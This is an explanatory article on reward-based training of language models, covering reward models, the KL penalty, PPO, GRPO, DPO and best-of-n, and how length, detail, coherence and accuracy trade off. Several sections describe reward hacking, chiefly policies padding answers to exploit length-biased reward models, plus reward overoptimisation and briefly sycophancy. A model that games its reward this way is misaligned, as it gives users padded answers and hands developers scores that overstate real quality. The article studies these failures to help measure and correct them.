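# Balancing competing preferences in reward-based training of language models: length, detail, coherence and accuracy

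## Reward models and the preferences they mix

Reward-based training is a stage in building a language model in which developers score the model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The scores represent what people want from an answer: correct facts, enough detail, a clear order and no wasted words. These preferences sometimes conflict. A longer answer has room for more facts but takes longer to read. Training still usually uses one number per answer, so much depends on how that number combines these preferences.

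### From sampled answers to a trained policy

The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. The developers first fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 10,000 example answers, which taught it to respond to a question instead of continuing the text. The resulting model was the starting policy. A policy is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. Next, the developers sampled competing answers to each of 33,000 prompts and had people say which was better. They used these judgements to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a score. Finally, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an optimiser shifted the policy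 towards answers that scored well.

Training recipes have added more stages since then. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a current recipe for open Swiss models in *Apertus 1.5*. They fine-tune on examples, then use reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, then train on preference pairs. The smaller of their two models also goes through a final stage guided by a written charter. The preference stage still depends on a judgement of which answer is better, and another language model now often makes that judgement.

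Judges commonly mark their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that even when the scale has eight steps, developers have tended to reduce this rating to a simple choice of A or B before fitting the reward model. Judges only compare the two answers shown, so the one they choose may still be incorrect.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

A comparison yields an order, and training needs a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If two answers A and B to the same question have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a judge prefers A is

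P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 of 100 comparisons. A's chance of winning is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A leads by two points. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same question.

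Training fits the reward model to the judges' choices, without using their reasons. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the judge's choice. If the judge chose A in the example, the loss is 0.31. If the judge chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the optimiser narrows the gap between the two scores and eventually reverses it.

### The KL penalty

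The reward model is a proxy: it approximates human judgement, and it does so best on answers like those the judges saw. A policy that chases the score without limit will drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting policy. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probability of an answer and its old one, taken over answers that the new policy produces. The number β sets the price of movement.

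Lambert derives the policy that solves this problem, which shows exactly how much protection the penalty gives. The policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, a plain answer and a padded one might be equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model scores the padded one 0.2 points higher. The padded answer then ends up 2.7 times as likely as the plain one when β is 0.2, 7.4 times as likely when β is 0.1, and about 55 times as likely when β is 0.05. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how a small bias in the reward can become a large one in the policy. A higher β reduces this bias but also limits every real improvement.

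### How PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-n use the score

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning method in the original recipe. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value function, predicts the score. The advantage is the score minus this prediction. PPO makes the answer's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also clips the update, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the desired direction.

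Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the value function. The policy generates a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is the difference between its score and the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If three answers contain the same facts and score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 only because longer answers score higher, the longest gets a positive advantage and the shortest a negative one.

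Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the starting policy, above that of the rejected one. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the reward model's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy being trained and its probability under the starting policy. A preference for length in the pairs therefore affects the policy directly, with no separate reward model to inspect.

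In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. Nothing needs retraining, so the signal is easy to change. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a related method in which prompted models compare candidate solutions on one aspect at a time and then vote. Raising the weight of the conciseness vote from zero to three shortened the selected solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, by 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% for GPT-5.2. It shortened solutions to problems from HMMT, another mathematics competition, by 8% and 14% respectively.

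### One question, three answers

In all of these methods the score decides what the policy becomes, so it matters what the score measures. Several of the qualities in play have names that people use loosely. Take the question of whether 1900 was a leap year, with a request to explain why or why not, and three possible answers:

- **Answer A.** No. It had 365 days.
- **Answer B.** That is a great question, and leap years are a fascinating topic! A leap year is a year with an extra day, which makes it longer than an ordinary year. Calendars have a long history, and Julius Caesar reformed the Roman one. 1900 was not a leap year, because not every year is a leap year. As mentioned, a leap year has an extra day. To sum up, then, 1900 was an ordinary year and not a leap year.
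- **Answer C.** No. A year is a leap year if it divides evenly by 4, except that a century year must also divide by 400. 1900 divides by 4 but not by 400, so it had 365 days. The exception exists because the seasons repeat about every 365.2422 days. A leap day every fourth year would make the average calendar year 365.25 days, which is slightly too long. Skipping three leap days every 400 years brings the average down to 365.2425.

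| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (words, whatever they say) | 5 | 79 | 79 |
| Detail (correct, specific facts) | 2 | 3 | about 9 |
| Verbosity (words beyond what the request calls for) | none | high | low, or moderate for a hurried reader |
| Completeness (share of the needed information) | verdict, no reason | verdict, circular reason | verdict and reason |
| Relevance (bearing on the question) | full | Caesar and the compliment are beside the point | full |
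| Coherence (order, no contradiction, no needless repetition) | good | poor: it repeats itself | good |

B and C are exactly the same length but differ in almost everything else. C is long and coherent, with each sentence following from the one before, so coherence as defined doesn't conflict with length. A is also coherent, but it is incomplete.

Verbosity is the hardest of these to define because it depends on the request. C answers the question in its first 36 words and then explains why the rule exists, which only some readers will want. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) told the annotators of *HelpSteer2*, a dataset with a separate rating for each quality, that answers of the same length may be verbose in one context and succinct in another. The top of their verbosity scale covers answers made long by repetition and answers made long by rich detail, so B and C could both be rated near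 it. Counting only the words beyond what the request calls for separates B and C better, but the judge must then decide what the request calls for.

### What a single score hides

Suppose a judge prefers C to A. C is longer, more detailed and more complete, so any of these could explain the choice, and more comparisons of the same kind would not show which. For example, suppose every answer in a training set uses ten words per fact. A reward model that gives 0.1 points per fact and another that gives 0.01 points per word would score every answer identically and so have the same loss. If the policy then starts to produce answers like B, which has three facts in 79 words, the first model scores B at 0.30 and the second at 0.79. Only pairs such as B and C, which have the same length but different content, would have revealed the difference beforehand.

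Length and content also tend to rise together in real data, though less neatly. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons on average, and people chose it in 60.2% of the same comparisons. Some of those longer answers were presumably better, so neither figure measures a preference for padding. The gap between the figures is more informative, since ten of the twelve judges chose longer answers more often than people did. Even so, part of the gap could arise because judges and people value the added content differently.

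Human ratings have a similar problem with accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check 900 model outputs for ten kinds of error, including repetition, irrelevance, self-contradiction and factual mistakes. A different group rated the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Much of the difference is probably because raters can spot a refusal at a glance but need effort to check a fact.

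Asking about each quality separately did not fully solve this. Hosking and colleagues also included answers that belonged to a different question. Annotators correctly marked these as irrelevant, but their bad general impression also led them to rate the answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on the question.

The models in that experiment are long out of date, but *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) also examined what raters reward, using a larger set of ratings from late 2023. In the study, 1,396 people first said how much seven qualities, such as factuality and helpfulness, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Length, formatting and the language of refusal, none of which the survey had mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures meant to capture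 the seven stated qualities. Even so, the ratings partly reflected what people said they wanted. Participants who put a high priority on a quality favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, which suggests that the text measures missed part of what readers saw. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments also gave length less weight when they rated.

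The mixture of preferences may also shift from one rating to the next. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in the same dataset received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests that a rating may depend mostly on whichever quality stands out to the judge at that moment. A reward model fitted to such ratings averages over judges and moments, and its single score does not show what went into the average.

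### The Pareto front

Once the qualities have separate measurements, it becomes possible to ask which of them really compete. Suppose a developer trains four versions of a policy and measures two things on the same set of questions, the average number of correct facts per answer and the average number of words:

| Version | Correct facts | Words |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 30 |
| Q | 6 | 70 |
| R | 9 | 130 |
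| S | 6 | 110 |

A reader who wants detail and brevity has no reason to choose S, since Q contains as many facts in 40 fewer words. The choice among P, Q and R is a matter of taste, because the versions with more facts are also longer. These three form the Pareto front, the set of balances that cannot be improved on either preference without losing on the other. The front depends on which versions are compared. A better base model or training method might produce six facts in 50 words, and Q would then no longer be on the front.

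The move from Q to R reflects a conflict in the task, because stating extra facts takes more words. The move from Q to S is waste, because it adds 40 words per answer and no facts. A faulty reward can produce this waste. If the reward for detail actually counts words, it scores S above Q, and S appears on the front in a chart based on that reward, as if it were a reasonable compromise between detail and brevity.

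## How pressure on one preference lowers another

Raising the weight on one preference normally makes the policy's answers score higher on it. Whether scores on another preference fall depends on how the two scores vary together across the policy's answers. For a policy trained with a KL penalty, a short derivation shows the size of the effect.

### The covariance of coherence and length

Suppose a developer rewards coherence and adds a bonus for length, hoping to get more detail. Each answer's reward is

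reward = coherence + a × length

where a is the weight on length. With this reward, the earlier formula for the best policy under the KL penalty turns an answer's starting probability p0 into

p = p0 × exp((coherence + a × length) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising answers, proves that this is the only solution.

Now raise a slightly. The logarithm of each answer's probability changes at the rate (length − mean length) / β, so answers longer than the current average become more likely and shorter ones less likely. Multiplying each answer's coherence by the change in its probability, and adding up over all answers, gives

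rate of change of mean coherence = Cov(coherence, length) / β

The covariance is the average product of the two qualities' deviations from their means. It is positive if longer answers tend to be more coherent and negative if they tend to be less so. It depends on the current policy's answers, so it changes as training changes the policy.

The same steps applied to length itself give Var(length) / β, and a variance is never negative. More weight on length therefore always lengthens the answers, unless they are all equally long already, but it lowers coherence only where longer answers tend to be less coherent. Dividing the rate for coherence by the rate for length cancels β and gives the change in coherence per unit of added length, which is the slope of the straight line that best fits coherence against length among the current answers. At any given policy, a stronger KL penalty makes both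 length and coherence change more slowly as the weight on length rises, but the change in coherence per unit of added length stays the same.

The covariance is calculated across answers to the same question. Hard questions may get longer and less coherent answers than easy ones, but training cannot replace an answer to one question with an answer to another, so this pattern has no effect here.

### A worked example

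Take a question with three possible answers. Length is in hundreds of tokens beyond the shortest answer, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Starting probability | Coherence | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |

The formula gives the best policy for each weight on length:

| Weight a | Short | Medium | Long | Mean coherence | Mean length | Rate of change of coherence |
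|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 36% | 3% | 0.97 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 41% | 17% | 0.83 | 0.54 | −0.49 |
| 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 0.47 | 1.20 | −0.84 |

Raising a from 0 to 1 halves the mean coherence, even though coherence keeps its full weight in the reward. The first half of the increase lowers coherence by 0.13 points and the second half lowers it by 0.36, because at the start the policy hardly ever gives the long, incoherent answer. A developer who tried a small bonus for length and saw little harm would underestimate the effect of a larger one.

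If the short answer is incoherent and the long answer is coherent, the same increase in a instead raises mean coherence from 0.88 to 0.99.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a more general version in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They were studying models' tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any bounded measure of behaviour. The total change in a behaviour, from the starting policy to the optimal one, equals its covariance with exp(reward / β) under the starting policy, divided by the average of exp(reward / β) under that same policy. When β is high, so that pressure is weak, a behaviour spreads if the answers that show it score higher on average than those that don't.

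Under strong pressure, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose 20% of answers are incoherent at the start and every coherent answer scores 1. Of the incoherent answers, 95% score 0.5 and 5% score 3, for an average of 0.625. With β at 1, the best policy gives incoherent answers 19% of the time, slightly less than at the start. Lowering β to 0.5 strengthens the pressure and raises the share to 43%. Comparing average scores would not have predicted this increase. Shapira and colleagues found the same pattern in best-of-n selection, where the number of samples sets the pressure.

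Because real runs stop short of the best policy, these results predict the direction of change better than its exact size.

### Three causes of a loss

Two preferences can pull apart for different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Two preferences can conflict in the task itself. A reward for detail will lengthen answers and a reward for brevity will remove facts, however well the developer measures both. The policy moves along the Pareto front, and someone has to choose a point on it, as with the choice among P, Q and R in the earlier table of four versions. Rewards for relevance and completeness can compete in the same way.

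Training can lower a quality people want if the reward omits it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this in a model where a person cares about several attributes that share a limited resource, and an optimiser increases a score that depends on only some of them. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could still raise the score by slightly lowering a missing attribute and using the freed resource to increase a rewarded one.

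This could happen in a summary limited to 120 words. Suppose each fact takes 10 words, and each remark on how the facts relate also takes 10. A reward for facts alone favours twelve facts and no connecting remarks, even if readers would prefer eight facts and four remarks. The word limit creates a conflict between detail and coherence, and twelve bare facts are on the Pareto front, but they are at its extreme end because the reward leaves out coherence. The remedy in this case is to add coherence to the reward.

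Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can end up arbitrarily worse off under two conditions. The first is that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while overall value stays above a fixed level, and the second is that the attribute missing from the reward has far enough to fall. Their example is a recommendation system that should serve advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. They rewarded each possible pair of these attributes, and overall value eventually fell below its starting point every time.

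It is less clear how far the theorems apply to real systems, a concern also raised in the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Language models differ from the theory because the KL penalty limits how far a quality left out of the reward can fall, and because qualities of text do not always draw on a shared resource. An answer can be both long and coherent, for example. The loss can still be large. In the worked example, if the reward is length alone and a is 1, mean coherence falls from 0.80 in the starting policy to 0.11, compared with 0.47 when the reward includes coherence.

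When a reward model has learned from the judges' choices to score length instead of quality, training produces padded answers, like those of version S in the earlier table. The policy has left the Pareto front, so changing the weights will not fix the problem. Lowering the weight on this supposed reward for detail will shorten the answers, but the reward will still not distinguish facts from filler. The developer needs to correct the judgements or the reward model.

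Researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) count verbosity among the surface features that survive when many preferences are compressed into one score. They argue that optimisation amplifies these features because they are easier to produce than real improvements.

### Reward overoptimisation

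A developer can also increase the pressure on the whole reward by lowering β, training for longer or selecting from more samples. Quality often improves at first and then declines while the reward keeps rising, which is called reward overoptimisation. The covariance explains this too. As 1/β rises, the mean of any quality changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy, so quality peaks when that covariance falls to zero.

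Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a small case that can be checked by hand:

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The reward ranks the three common outputs correctly but overrates the two rare ones. Mean quality rises from 0.31 to 0.67 as β falls to about 0.17, where output 3 makes up more than half of the answers. At β = 0.05, mean quality is down to 0.40, and the rare outputs, 4 and 5, together make up 80% of answers, up from 4% under the starting policy.

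Wahi also tries a reward that overrates output 1, the most common output. True quality then falls from the start, so it does not always rise at first. The harm depends on more than the KL distance, because a small move towards an overrated answer can do more damage than a large move away from it.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-n and some related methods under certain mathematical conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as pressure rises. Quality can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They also describe how to find the turning point using a sample of answers that have both a reward score and a trusted quality score.

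The best-known measurements are older and come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more quality ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

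The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (u − v × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (u − v × log d)

u measures the early gain and v the later loss. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = u / 2v and its height is u² / 4v, so halving v doubles both the peak's height and the distance at which it occurs. Larger proxy models had a smaller v. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples.

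Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not make overoptimisation noticeably worse, although they compared only two sizes. In their PPO runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. This is consistent with the derivation above, in which β affects how quickly one preference is traded for another, but not how much of one is lost for a given gain in the other. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

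Earlier work found no simple rule for the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The best attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the allowed KL distance or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested the data part of this rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, trained on noise-free labels, the rule explained 99% of the variation in peak quality across dataset sizes, while a straight line explained 57%. Leaving constants aside, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. A policy that moves further than its data can support risks overoptimisation. In these tests, they selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

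A gold model makes such experiments affordable, but it also defines what counts as quality. If the gold model favoured padding, its score would rise as the policy padded its answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also mention seeing optimised policies give very long answers where short ones would have been better.

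### The 2023 test of length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO in three settings: WebGPT (general questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions with preferences taken from upvotes), and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). Answers grew longer in all three.

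To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. Any gain within a bucket could not come from a shift to longer answers. In a second experiment, they dropped the learned reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
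|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned one. This is strong evidence that the learned rewards added little beyond length that these judges could detect. It does not show that the judges cared only about length. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to write more descriptively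 to reach its target length. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The published samples show both effects. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the WebGPT model gave one sentence about muscle memory before training. After training, it gave a long paragraph that began with muscle control, digressed into medical conditions and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. But on a multiple-choice question about magnets, the model went from a wrong answer to the right one, though it added a lot of unrequested explanation.

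The preference data favored length only modestly, with the longer answer preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet among answers to the same question, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. Singhal and colleagues attribute this to training, during which the models made little progress on most pairs and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

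The Stack results are the clearest sign that the problem came from the reward rather than the task. The researchers rebalanced the Stack preference pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation between reward and length dropped to about −0.09, and the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before any training. The judges still preferred them to the standard PPO policy's answers in 57% of comparisons. But rebalancing left the WebGPT reward model close to guessing and barely changed the correlation on RLCD. As the covariance rule predicts, training on a harmlessness reward model whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length did not lengthen the answers.

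The percentages should be treated with some caution. The 2% for WebGPT rests on few comparable cases, because answers before and after training overlapped so little in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together, the share was 15%. Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, which probably raised the share for Stack. The models were small, and training capped answers at 156 or 256 tokens. The win rates came from simulated judges built on OpenAI models of the time, and these judges may have favoured longer answers.

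Later work supports that last concern. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), correcting for length in AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of chat answers, raised its agreement with the Arena leaderboard from 0.94 to 0.98. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates a preference for length from a preference for completeness by testing judges on answers with added filler and answers with content cut off. Three of the five judges favoured the filler, while a Claude model marked it down slightly. All five usually recognised the more complete answer when the shorter one lacked content. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several newer reward models instead penalise verbosity, sometimes enough to prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

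## Defining and labelling each preference separately

Since a comparison doesn't show which quality decided the choice, the first step is to ask about each quality separately. Developers mostly either have people rate every answer on a few fixed scales or have someone write a list of yes-or-no criteria for each request. In both cases the reward depends on the definitions, and common definitions often mix several qualities or leave some out.

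### The HelpSteer scales

For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people rate 37,120 model answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. *HelpSteer2* (2024) kept the attributes and scale and added tick boxes for particular faults.

| Attribute | Definition in both datasets | Added in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall | – |
| Correctness | No errors, and everything the request requires | Tick boxes for false, irrelevant or missing information and for an uncorrected false premise |
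| Coherence | Consistent, easy to follow, no contradictions, no redundant or repeated information | Tick boxes for repetition, changes of style and contradictions |
| Complexity | From a child's vocabulary (0) to an expert's (4) | – |
| Verbosity | From the bare minimum (0) to lengthy or wordy (4), given what the request calls for | A note that very long lists usually count as verbose |

The correctness rating measures completeness as well as accuracy. An answer can score 1 because it is mostly wrong or because it is mostly incomplete, so a reward based on this rating also favours fuller answers, which take more words. HelpSteer2 has separate tick boxes for these faults, but Wang and colleagues trained their reward models on the dataset to predict only the five scores.

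The definition of coherence, by contrast, favours shorter answers because it forbids redundancy, so cutting a repeated sentence makes an answer more coherent as well as shorter. Any tendency for coherent answers in this data to be brief would therefore partly reflect the wording of the guidelines. It isn't clear how strictly raters applied the rule against redundancy, though. The descriptions of the individual scores mention contradictions and confusing passages but not repetition. One worked example in the HelpSteer2 guidelines is a list of eczema treatments in which eight items begin "Try over-the-counter" and the last breaks off mid-word. The guidelines give it the top score for both coherence and verbosity.

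In both datasets, annotators rate verbosity relative to the request. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" scores 0 for verbosity, and an eight-word sentence with the same meaning scores 2, or average. In the HelpSteer guidelines, a 39-word summary also scores 2, because the user asked for two sentences.

### Rater agreement and correlations

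In HelpSteer, one rater scored each answer. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used about 1,000 raters and had at least three of them rate each answer, so they could measure how well raters agreed. They used a weighted kappa, a statistic that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

| | Agreement, first attempt | Agreement, final data | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
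|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | – | – | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Agreement rose partly because the instructions became clearer, for example about whether coherence includes consistency with earlier turns of a conversation. It also rose because the researchers filtered the ratings. They kept the three ratings closest to each other out of as many as five, removed raters who often disagreed with the rest, and dropped answers whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. This filtering removed about half of the annotations. A new group of raters following the same guidelines would probably agree less than the final figures suggest.

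Agreement on coherence stayed low, perhaps because the scores varied so little. The average answer scored 3.64 out of 4, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all answers get the same score. A reward built on these ratings might identify incoherent answers, but it would be a poor guide to which of two readable answers is better organised.

Correctness has the opposite problem, because its correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness means that the two ratings share 89% of their variation and the second adds little to the first. Accurate answers may tend to be more helpful. But raters' overall impressions can also affect how they judge particular qualities. Hosking and colleagues, for example, found that raters marked off-topic answers as less factual. The correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

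The correlation for verbosity fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the HelpSteer2 raters were less swayed by wordiness. But the average answer also grew from 497 characters to 1,493. If many of the HelpSteer answers were too short, extra words would have improved them but done little for the longer HelpSteer2 answers, so the correlation could have fallen even with identical raters.

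A developer who wants to use the covariance rule to trade coherence against length needs to know how the two vary together among answers to the same request. The figures above instead relate each attribute to helpfulness across all requests. Both datasets are public, so a developer could estimate the missing relation, although HelpSteer2 has only two answers per request.

Wang and colleagues also tested what each HelpSteer label contributed. They trained a model on answers marked with their scores, asked it for answers with top scores, and then repeated the training, leaving out one label each time. Without the correctness label, the model's score on MT Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.54 to 6.92, the largest drop for any single label. Without the helpfulness label, its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 56.1% to 57.5%. This rise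 may reflect a conflict between helpfulness and correctness despite their high correlation, but the difference is small.

### Training on ratings and comparisons together

Ratings have two advantages over comparisons. A rating of 4 is intended to mean the same thing for every request, whereas a Bradley–Terry score only ranks answers to the same request. A reward model that predicts verbosity separately also lets the developer ignore or subtract that score when combining the attributes. However, ratings cost more to collect. HelpSteer2 has ratings for 10,681 requests, while HH-RLHF, an older public dataset, has more than 160,000 comparisons.

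*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that the best rating-based and preference-based models did about equally well on RewardBench, scoring 93.0% and 92.7%. RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Further training the rating-based model on preferences raised its score to 93.7%. The best rating-based model predicted only helpfulness, so the other four scores were not needed to do well on this test. But RewardBench measures only overall choices, so these results don't establish whether a separate verbosity score is useful for other purposes.

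Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained both kinds of score on one shared network. One output learned from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry loss, and the others learned to match the ratings by minimising squared error. The two sets of data didn't have to cover the same answers. With 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, joint training raised accuracy on RewardBench for both kinds of output:

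| Output tested | Overall, trained alone | Overall, trained jointly | Hard chat pairs, alone | Hard chat pairs, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score, Gemma 2B | 64.2% | 71.0% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Attribute scores, Gemma 2B | 55.8% | 65.4% | 39.0% | 39.3% |
| Attribute scores, Mistral 7B | 66.0% | 79.9% | 60.1% | 61.8% |

The hard chat pairs, which pair a good answer with an excellent one, are closest to the choices that arise late in policy training. Comparisons hardly improved the attribute scores on these pairs. Ratings improved the preference score more, but it was still less accurate than chance.

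When Zhang and colleagues trained the two models as separate networks and averaged their scores, best-of-n selection on unfamiliar requests did worse than with the preference model alone, because the attribute model was too weak. So the two help each other when they share a network, because the attribute model, which has few ratings to train on, can then use what the network learns from the many comparisons. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that people tend to prefer answers with higher attribute scores. A plain average of the HelpSteer2 attributes does not fit this assumption well, since it counts verbosity as a merit.

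### Rubrics and the reward for mentioning things

Five fixed attributes can't capture what a particular request needs. Annotators can also mark the exact passage that contains an error, which matters later for setting weights. A cheaper and now common alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria for one request, which a language model checks one by one. Shan and Shao (2026) note in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques are more informative but hard to turn into a number.

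Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, give a typical scoring formula:

score = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

The score runs from 0 to 1. It looks neutral about length, but it isn't if most criteria have the form "mentions X".

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a real rubric for a question about the age range in which children commonly experience nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation of the elbow. One sentence can answer it: "Usually between 1 and 4 years of age, most often between 2 and 3." We can use five of the rubric's criteria, shortened and equally weighted, to compare that sentence with a fuller answer and with a padded one that covers the same points but repeats them and adds advice on treatment.

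| Criterion | Short (14 words) | Full (about 70 words) | Padded (about 200 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the usual ages, 1 to 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| States the peak, 2 to 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Mentions the wider range, 6 months to 5 or 6 years | no | yes | yes |
| Mentions that cases are very rare after 7 | no | yes | yes |
| Mentions loose ligaments as a cause | no | yes | yes |
| **Score** | **0.4** | **1.0** | **1.0** |

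If GRPO compares these three answers, the short one gets an advantage of −1.4 and the other two get +0.7 each. Training then moves the policy away from the short answer and treats the full and padded answers as equally good.

The policy's input also doesn't include the rubric, so the policy has to predict the criteria. Suppose an extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting one more of the five criteria. Adding that sentence raises the expected score by 0.02, and it can't lower the score unless it contradicts an earlier part of the answer. This reward alone therefore favours longer answers.

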